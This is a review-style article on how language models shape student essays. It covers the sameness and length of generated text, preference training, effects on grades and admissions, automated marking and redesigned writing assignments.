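The models used words like "challenge", "growth", "community" and "resilience" more often than applicants did, and many of these words appear in the essay questions. Applicants made more use of words like "year", "still" and "friend". When given an applicant's background, the models tended to state it outright, as in a GPT-4o essay that opens "Growing up in Lexington, South Carolina, with my Asian heritage".

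Admissions essays written by language models tend to sound like one kind of applicant. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a classifier labeled 74 to 90 percent of generated essays as written by students with college-educated parents, compared with about half of the real ones. The classifier was trained on human essays, so it may have been responding to polish.

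Four facts about a person also give a model very little material. Thousands of applicants are Asian women from California with college-educated parents, and their essays differ because different things have happened to them. The experiments with old admissions essays fit this explanation, since the essays were less alike when models revised a student's own story than when they had only the question. A student who supplies a detailed anecdote may get a much more distinctive essay than this test suggests.

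### Why the answers are alike

The usual explanation has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those odds. A setting called temperature, *T*, sharpens or flattens them:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model continues "Time is a" with "river" 60 percent of the time, "thief" 30 percent and "weaver" 10 percent. Two students who each ask it for a metaphor will get the same one 46 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 78, 20 and 2 percent and raises the chance of a match to 65 percent.

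Sourati and colleagues name this preference for probable continuations as a cause of sameness, but they didn't test this. It can't be the whole explanation. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses words with exactly the probabilities it learned. If those probabilities matched the variety of human writing, its answers would be as varied as people's. Jiang and colleagues ran their main test at that temperature and still found very similar answers. When they doubled the temperature, with a filter to keep the text coherent, 61 percent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity.

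Training on human preferences is a better-supported cause. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers collect people's judgements of its answers, train a second program (a reward model) to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model to score well. In the standard mathematical version, the adjusted probability of an answer *y* is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

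where π<sub>0</sub> is its probability before this training, *r* is its reward and *β* controls how far the model may move from where it started. Imagine two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by only 0.2. With *β* = 0.1, the better-scoring answer becomes *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. An even split has turned into 88 to 12. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a trivial preference can nearly eliminate a perfectly good alternative.

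The most direct evidence for this step is the contrast Padmakumar and He found between InstructGPT and GPT-3, which had no such training. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), who found that this kind of training reduces the range of concepts in models' answers.

Jiang and colleagues add a possible reason. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when people rated the answers about equally good. If reward models score equally good answers differently, training would magnify those differences. However, correlations tend to shrink when the things being compared are nearly equal, so some of this drop would appear even with an excellent reward model.

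According to KQED, Jiang thinks preference training is creating the sameness. But the paper leaves open whether the cause is the original training data, the preference training, memorised text or something else. It also suggests that models from competing companies may give similar answers because they share training data or have learned from one another's output. Companies keep most details of their training secret, so this explanation remains a guess.

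The last step is that many students put the same question to these models. This is plausible but inferred, since researchers have not yet measured how often students in one class type in nearly the same prompt. Students in a class share an assignment, and pasting it in is the easiest way to use it. Jiang and colleagues found that even paraphrased questions led to some identical phrases. More deliberate changes to the prompt help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet with startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

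### Why the answers run long

In March 2023, Herbold and colleagues asked ChatGPT for essays of about 200 words because they had noticed it tended to write more than they wanted. The older version averaged 248 words and the newer one 254, both about a quarter more than requested.

When nobody sets a length, the difference between language models and people can be much larger. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked both how drone operators should handle people's data. The median answer was 12 words for people and 31 for the models. People typically raised one theme, while the models raised four.

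Covering more themes also makes answers more alike. Suppose a question has six reasonable themes. Two people who each choose one at random will agree a sixth of the time, but if each covers four, they must share at least two. In the drone survey, the models' answers had a higher average similarity than people's (0.535 against 0.347), though longer texts may score higher simply because they are longer. Part of both the length and the sameness could therefore come from a model listing most of the obvious points where a student would have picked one.

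Preference training could also explain why models write so much. Evaluators, both people and programs, tend to favour the longer of two answers, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Under the formula for preference training, if an extra 100 words raised the reward by 0.2, the longer answer would become 7.4 times as likely relative to the shorter one. This is a reasonable explanation of the models' habits, but its link to the growth of student essays is an inference. Evaluators also don't always prefer length. The teachers in the study by Herbold and colleagues rated ChatGPT's essays above the students', which were over a third longer.

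Models may also lengthen essays indirectly, when students use them for feedback. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, 28 percent of the models' comments were requests to elaborate or write more, compared with 18 percent of human comments. Students who follow this advice will hand in longer essays even if they copy nothing from the model, but how often they follow it is unknown.

None of this makes long essays inevitable, since a student can ask the model to shorten its answer.

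### From a model's answer to a student's essay

Rewriting and generation tests use a model's unedited output. They can't show how many students submit text from a model or how much they change it first.

*Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on college writing classes that allowed AI and gave guidance on using it. Students mostly used it for brainstorming and research, and rarely had it write whole essays. Students may use AI differently in classes without guidance. Brainstorming with a model could still make essays more alike if the model gives everyone the same ideas, even though students write the sentences themselves.

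Even partial editing could remove most of the added sameness. In the earlier example, a step of 0.3 in a shared direction raised the similarity of two essays from 0.40 to 0.45. If both students reversed half of that step while editing, the similarity would fall to 0.413, which would remove about three quarters of the increase.

But students who rely on a model most may have little desire to edit. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues on money and happiness, heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result.

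## Grades, admission decisions and changes to assessment

Changes in student writing don't necessarily affect grades or university admission in proportion to their size. The evidence comes from course grades, raters who score essays one at a time, and admission decisions.

### Grades after ChatGPT

Psychology students' reports at Warwick became more formal and more varied in vocabulary after ChatGPT's release, but *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* found "no discernible shifts" in their grades or examiners' feedback.

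The University of Warwick's summary suggests that markers still care mainly about reasoning, interpretation and argument. Replacing "shows" with "underscores" doesn't help a psychology student choose the right test or explain the result correctly, which can earn much of a report's mark.

Marks may also have stayed the same for administrative reasons. British universities usually moderate marks by having a second examiner or a board check them, and an average well above last year's may prompt questions. Markers may also become stricter on their own, because someone who has read forty polished reports starts to expect polish. If every report improved by 5 marks and every marker became 5 marks stricter, the average wouldn't change.

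The unchanged feedback slightly favours the first explanation, since a marker could hold the average at 62 and still write "clearly expressed" more often. But stricter markers would probably write stricter comments too. A better test would be to mix undated reports from 2019 and 2025 and have the same examiners mark them all. If the later reports scored higher, the standard must have risen. Separate marks for argument and expression would also show whether polished writing is making up for weaker reasoning, which stable totals can't rule out.

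If students are earning higher grades with AI, grades should rise most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, tested this on the records of 138,386 American students from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to extract from 36,357 syllabi how much of each final grade came from work that students could do with AI out of the instructor's sight, such as take-home essays and problem sets. In simplified form, their estimate is

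$$\text{effect} = \Delta\text{grades}_{\text{more exposed courses}} - \Delta\text{grades}_{\text{less exposed courses}}$$

where Δ is the change from before ChatGPT's release to after it. Grade inflation that affects all courses equally cancels out.

The pandemic makes it harder to compare grades before and after ChatGPT. In 2020 and 2021 courses moved towards take-home work, and grading probably became more lenient. Nobody knows how much of this had worn off by late 2022, so the researchers ran the analysis twice. They found no significant rise in grades when they assumed that the pandemic's effects had faded, and a small rise when they assumed that the effects had lasted. They could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 on a four-point scale, about a third of the step from B− to B.

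An instructor who grades on a curve can keep the average fixed however good the work gets, so a flat average alone is weak evidence that the work didn't improve. But a curve doesn't stop students from changing rank. If AI let weaker students overtake stronger ones, pre-college test scores should have become worse predictors of grades in courses more exposed to AI. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no detectable decline in their predictive power.

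Studies at two other universities did find rising grades. According to the same paper, Hausman and colleagues (2026) studied about 36,000 students at an Israeli university and found that grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mostly on take-home work. The biggest gains were near the 25th percentile, so grades bunched together and fewer students failed. However, the estimates are no longer significant in the strictest comparisons, which use only courses that stayed in the same category throughout. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) cites figures from researchers in Israel that grew from 1 point in 2022–23 to 1.5 points in 2023–24. A study by Chirikov at a public university in Texas also found a rise.

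On a common scale, the three universities' results are mostly too close to tell apart statistically. The researchers disagree more about whether such small rises matter. The American and Israeli estimates also cover problem sets and take-home exams, so they can't show what happened to essay marks.

In *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2027) followed three cohorts of a first-year computing course at the University of Auckland, from 2024 to 2026. Each student wrote two essays of 400 to 500 words on ethical questions, such as whether computers will displace jobs, and reported whether they had used AI. For 2025 and 2026 the researchers could link these reports to marks.

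Students who used AI for the second essay scored 0.05 points higher out of 7 in 2025 and 0.35 points higher out of 16 in 2026, after adjusting for their score on the first essay. Neither difference was significant. The 95 percent interval for 2026 runs from −0.32 to 1.02, so an advantage of about one point is still possible.

An effect would have been hard to detect in this course. The 2026 essays averaged nearly 15 out of 16, which left little room to improve, and only about 7 percent of students did not use AI that year. Adjusting for the first essay may also remove part of the effect, since most students used AI on both essays. If AI had added a full point to each essay in 2026, the adjustment would have removed about 0.29 points of that gain. The unadjusted averages were close too, at 14.83 for students who used AI and 14.50 for the others.

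### The same students a week later

In the randomized experiment at Middlebury College, AI raised the essays' ratings. Contractor and Reyes recruited graders online, all with a master's degree or a doctorate. Three or four graders scored each essay from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the writer had been allowed to use AI. The researchers averaged these scores with a language model's and report that the results hold with the human or model scores alone.

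Essays by students with access to AI scored 0.45 points higher than the control group's average of 5.50, a gain of 0.34 standard deviations. The clearest gains were in organization, accuracy and style. Gains in the use of evidence and in answering the question were smaller and could be due to chance.

About a week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same subject, answering a new question without AI. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who never had access to AI.

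| What students did with AI in the first session | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, for example by asking for explanations | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Did both | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Had it do the work | +1.50 | −0.14 |
| Everyone with access | +0.34 | +0.24 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average student who had AI do the work would rank above about 93 percent of the control group on the first essay but only about 44 percent on the second. A teacher who saw only the first essay would greatly overestimate what that student could do alone.

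Only seven students had AI do all the work, and they chose to do so. They may have been less interested in the subject or less confident, so the figure of 1.50 isn't a reliable estimate of how delegating would affect other students. The drop of 1.64 is somewhat better evidence because it comes from comparing the seven students with themselves, so it doesn't depend on their initial ability.

The gain from AI averaged 0.34 but was uneven. Multiplying each group's gain by its size suggests that more than three quarters of the total came from the 27 students who had AI do at least some of the work. The 46 who only worked with it handed in essays barely better than the control group's.

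Students with access to AI were not worse off on average. The essays they wrote without it scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this could be chance (p = 0.083), and they did better on a knowledge test right after the first essay. Asking a model to explain CRISPR may well teach a student something, and that knowledge would then improve the next essay.

### Does a longer essay earn a higher mark?

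Longer essays tend to get higher marks, at least in some settings. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), the rank correlation between essay length and human scores was 0.73. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 on ASAP 2.0, a large collection of school essays. A correlation of that size means length alone could predict about half the variation in scores.

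Students who know the material and write fluently can write more in the time available, so length has been a fairly good sign of skill. This could explain why longer essays get higher marks, even if adding words doesn't itself raise the mark. A language model breaks the connection between length and skill because it can add 200 words for a student who has nothing more to say. If markers have been relying on length, even without realising it, they may at first overrate such essays and later learn to ignore length.

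Programs that mark essays depend on length too, but studies disagree about whether they depend on it more or less than people do. For the language models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the median correlation between score and length was only 0.42. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* also found its model less sensitive to length than people on ASAP 2.0, but about equally sensitive on a second set of essays (0.39 against 0.37) and somewhat more sensitive on a third.

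A test on university essays found the opposite. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes how three models marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Unlike human examiners, all three models gave higher marks for length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity.

These findings are consistent if human markers differ more between settings than the models do. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the correlation between human scores and length ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the question, while the relationship between the models' scores and length was much the same for every question. University examiners often mark essays with a word limit, so they learn little from length and have reason to disregard it. A model that gives the same moderate credit for length in both settings would give it less weight than a school marker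 does and more than a university examiner does. Nobody seems to have tested this with the same models on both kinds of essay.

Grades also depend on the mark scheme. The Auckland course's 2025 scheme gave three of its seven points for length, clarity and organization, one each, and a chatbot can help with all three in seconds. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean undergraduates used a 100-point scheme to mark 24 essays by language models and six by students. The models' essays earned more points for form and organization, and a higher total. The students' essays came first or tied for first on both measures of creativity, although the three readers often disagreed about those. The study had only six student essays, and the readers knew which were which, so it only illustrates how a scheme with many points for form can favour a model.

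Automated marking could also change how students write. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the full report on the British essays, notes that many students ask language models for feedback on their work. A student who keeps revising until the model's mark goes up may end up with a longer essay and fancier vocabulary but no better argument, even without pasting in any AI text.

### Admission decisions

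In the 2024 admissions cycle at the engineering-focused university, applicants whose essays looked more like a model's writing were less likely to get in. Lee and colleagues estimated how the odds of admission change with α, their score for the share of model-like text:

$$\frac{\text{odds at } \alpha}{\text{odds at } 0} = e^{\beta\alpha}$$

The estimated β was −0.92 for applicants who paid the fee and −1.95 for those with a fee waiver. At α = 0.13, the study's threshold for heavy use, the odds of admission were 11 percent lower for applicants who paid and 22 percent lower for those with a waiver.

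That year, 26.3 percent of applicants without a waiver were admitted or placed on the waiting list, compared with 12.3 percent of those with one. When the fall in odds is converted to probabilities, an α of 0.13 goes with a drop to about 24.0 percent for the first group and 9.8 percent for the second. The relative loss is about twice as large for the poorer applicants, but the losses in percentage points are nearly equal (2.3 and 2.5).

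The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Based on the published interval, the extra reduction in fee-waiver applicants' odds at this level of α could be about 2 to 22 percent.

These figures are associations, and they could arise in several ways even if no admissions officer marked anyone down for using AI. The researchers adjusted for grades, test scores, school type, honours and some facts about the family, but not for recommendation letters or how interesting the applicant's story was. For example, someone who starts the essay the night before the deadline may rely on ChatGPT and also submit an application that is weaker in other ways.

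Essays written without AI can also score above zero. An essay about overcoming a setback through perseverance may well do so, and admissions officers may have been tired of such essays long before 2022. Running the same analysis on applications from before ChatGPT would help show whether the penalty is for AI or for clichés.

Readers' suspicion might still be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that admissions officers may trust a polished essay less when the rest of the file doesn't match it, which could hurt poorer applicants more. Adjusting for eleven measures of style shrank the difference between the groups by only 7 percent, so those measures don't capture whatever causes it. The researchers propose a more direct test, in which readers would get otherwise identical applications with different amounts of AI help in the essay.

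The gap in success rates between richer and poorer applicants grew from 10.7 percentage points before ChatGPT to 14.0 in 2024. But the gap had already begun to grow in 2022, so language models can't have caused all of the increase. Isley and colleagues, who studied applications to a public policy master's program, also say that AI-written essays are penalized.

### Why raters found the later essays more creative

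By contrast, in their four-university study of personal statements, Moon and colleagues found that raters judged essays from after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even though the ideas in them were less varied. The rise in word variety explained the higher ratings.

Suppose that a rater's score for creativity, in standard deviations, is

$$\text{creativity} = 0.5 \times \text{word variety} + 0.2 \times \text{idea variety}$$

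If word variety rises by 0.3 and idea variety falls by 0.3, creativity changes by 0.15 − 0.06 = +0.09. The rater does value ideas, but values words more, so the essay gets a higher score. (The weights are invented. The study's abstract gives only the direction of the result.)

As with length, vocabulary stops being a useful shortcut for raters once a model can supply varied words without varied ideas.

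Raters, both human and AI, did not notice the sameness even when they considered many essays together, as admissions officers do when they read many in a row. A reader may not remember the fortieth essay well enough to see how much the ninetieth resembles it.

The two admissions studies are compatible because Moon and colleagues compared essays from before and after ChatGPT, whereas Lee and colleagues compared applicants within one year. Essays overall could seem more creative even if the applicants who rely most on AI do worse than their competitors. Admissions officers also look for more than creativity, and they can compare the essay with the rest of the file.

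### How similar quality leads to wrong rankings

Essays can become less useful to an assessor even if nobody objects to AI. Suppose three students would write essays worth 50, 60 and 70 without help. Their marker is equally likely to mark each essay 3 points too high or 3 points too low. These errors can change the gap between two students by at most 6 points, and the students are at least 10 points apart, so the marker always ranks them correctly.

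Now suppose all three students use a language model, their essays are worth 58, 60 and 62, and the marker makes the same errors. The first student may get 61 and the third 59, which reverses their order. Only four of the eight equally likely combinations of errors leave all three students in the right order.

The same thing happens in a large class. If true quality and marking error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ<sub>quality</sub> and σ<sub>error</sub>, the share of pairs that a marker puts in the wrong order is

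$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}}\right)$$

| Spread of true quality | Marking error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 15% |
| 5 points | 5 points | 25% |
| 2.5 points | 5 points | 35% |

With no differences in quality at all, the figure would be 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

This calculation depends on how similar the essays are in quality, not in wording or ideas. A hundred essays could make the same argument with very different degrees of skill. There is little evidence yet that student essays have become more similar in quality. The Israeli grades did become more similar, but they cover much more than essays, and at the American university test scores predicted grades about as well as before.

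Marks can also bunch together because the marker avoids extremes. In the British test of AI marking, every model gave, on average, several points less to an essay that examiners had given 75 and several points more to one they had given 50. The models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* gave 97 percent of essays a score of 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 percent for human markers. If a marker only compresses the scale, students stay in the same order and a university could spread the marks out again, but no adjustment can recover the differences between students whose essays have become equally good.

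### Changing the assignment

The free online course in Helsinki has the most obvious problem, because it gives certificates to people no teacher ever meets. Leppänen and colleagues question whether courses that rely on essays are still suitable where honesty matters, for example when a university wants its certificates to hold their value. They mention supervised online exams as a remedy but call them "relatively invasive and costly", and a free course might not be able to afford them.

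Universities differ widely in how much writing they supervise. In the test of AI marking, all the Cambridge essays were written in exam halls, while those from Manchester Metropolitan University were all coursework. At the large American university, the share of the final grade based on unsupervised work peaked during the pandemic and has since fallen, although the median is still above its pre-pandemic level. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues think this may be one reason why grades hardly changed. But the fall began before ChatGPT came out, so much of it may be a return to normal after the pandemic.

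Colando and colleagues report that some statistics instructors have gone further and replaced all their projects with in-class exams. They oppose this, arguing that an exam can't fully reproduce the work of taking a dataset from first look to written conclusion. An exam essay also tests how well students write quickly and from memory, which is a different skill from revising a draft over two weeks.

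Oral exams let an instructor hear students explain their work in their own words, but they take a lot of staff time and can make students anxious. In autumn 2025, 230 students submitted a report in the Carnegie Mellon course. Examining each student for 15 minutes would take 57.5 hours, not including marking.

Colando and colleagues also propose short, targeted writing tasks. An instructor might hand out a dataset, some background and the results, and ask students to write only the introduction. Students would have to explain why the problem matters, describe what is already known, identify a gap and present the analysis as a way to fill it. The tasks focus on introductions and discussions, the parts students seem most likely to hand over to AI. Colando and colleagues hope that students who know how to write an introduction will be less tempted to have a model do it.

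The proposal is untested and may not work as intended. A model can write a short introduction as easily as a long report, so students would have to do the task in class to show what they can do alone. If every student follows the same four steps, their introductions may also become more alike even without AI. Teachers may reasonably accept this if the introductions are better, but it would make any later study of sameness harder to interpret.

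Another suggestion is to have students look for errors and unstated assumptions in a model's analysis. This would involve a tool they already use, though it tests reading and judgement more than writing.

The Auckland course changed its assignment in 2026. Students had to write a full draft on their own, then ask an AI tool to refine it without rewriting it. They had to reject any suggestion that changed their argument, and submit the draft, the final essay and a short reflection together. They also had to fill in a form about their use of AI, and anyone who left out the draft or the form got zero.

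Shakil and colleagues report that the share of students using AI rose from about two thirds to 93 percent, which is to be expected because the instructions tell students to use it. On the first essay, the share of AI users who brainstormed with it fell from 47 percent in 2025 to 15 percent in 2026, while the share who used it for grammar and style rose from 61 to 91 percent. In about four fifths of submissions, markers saw signs that students had thought critically about the AI's suggestions.

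There was no comparison group in 2026, and the essay topics and mark scheme changed in the same year, so the new workflow may not have caused these differences. Nobody checked how consistently the markers judged critical thinking. The arrangement also gives markers more to read for an assignment worth only 8 percent of the final grade. A student could still have a model write the "independent" draft.

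The researchers didn't measure whether the essays became more alike, but they have the drafts and final essays needed to check. If the final essays are more similar to one another than the drafts are, the revision with AI is the likely cause.
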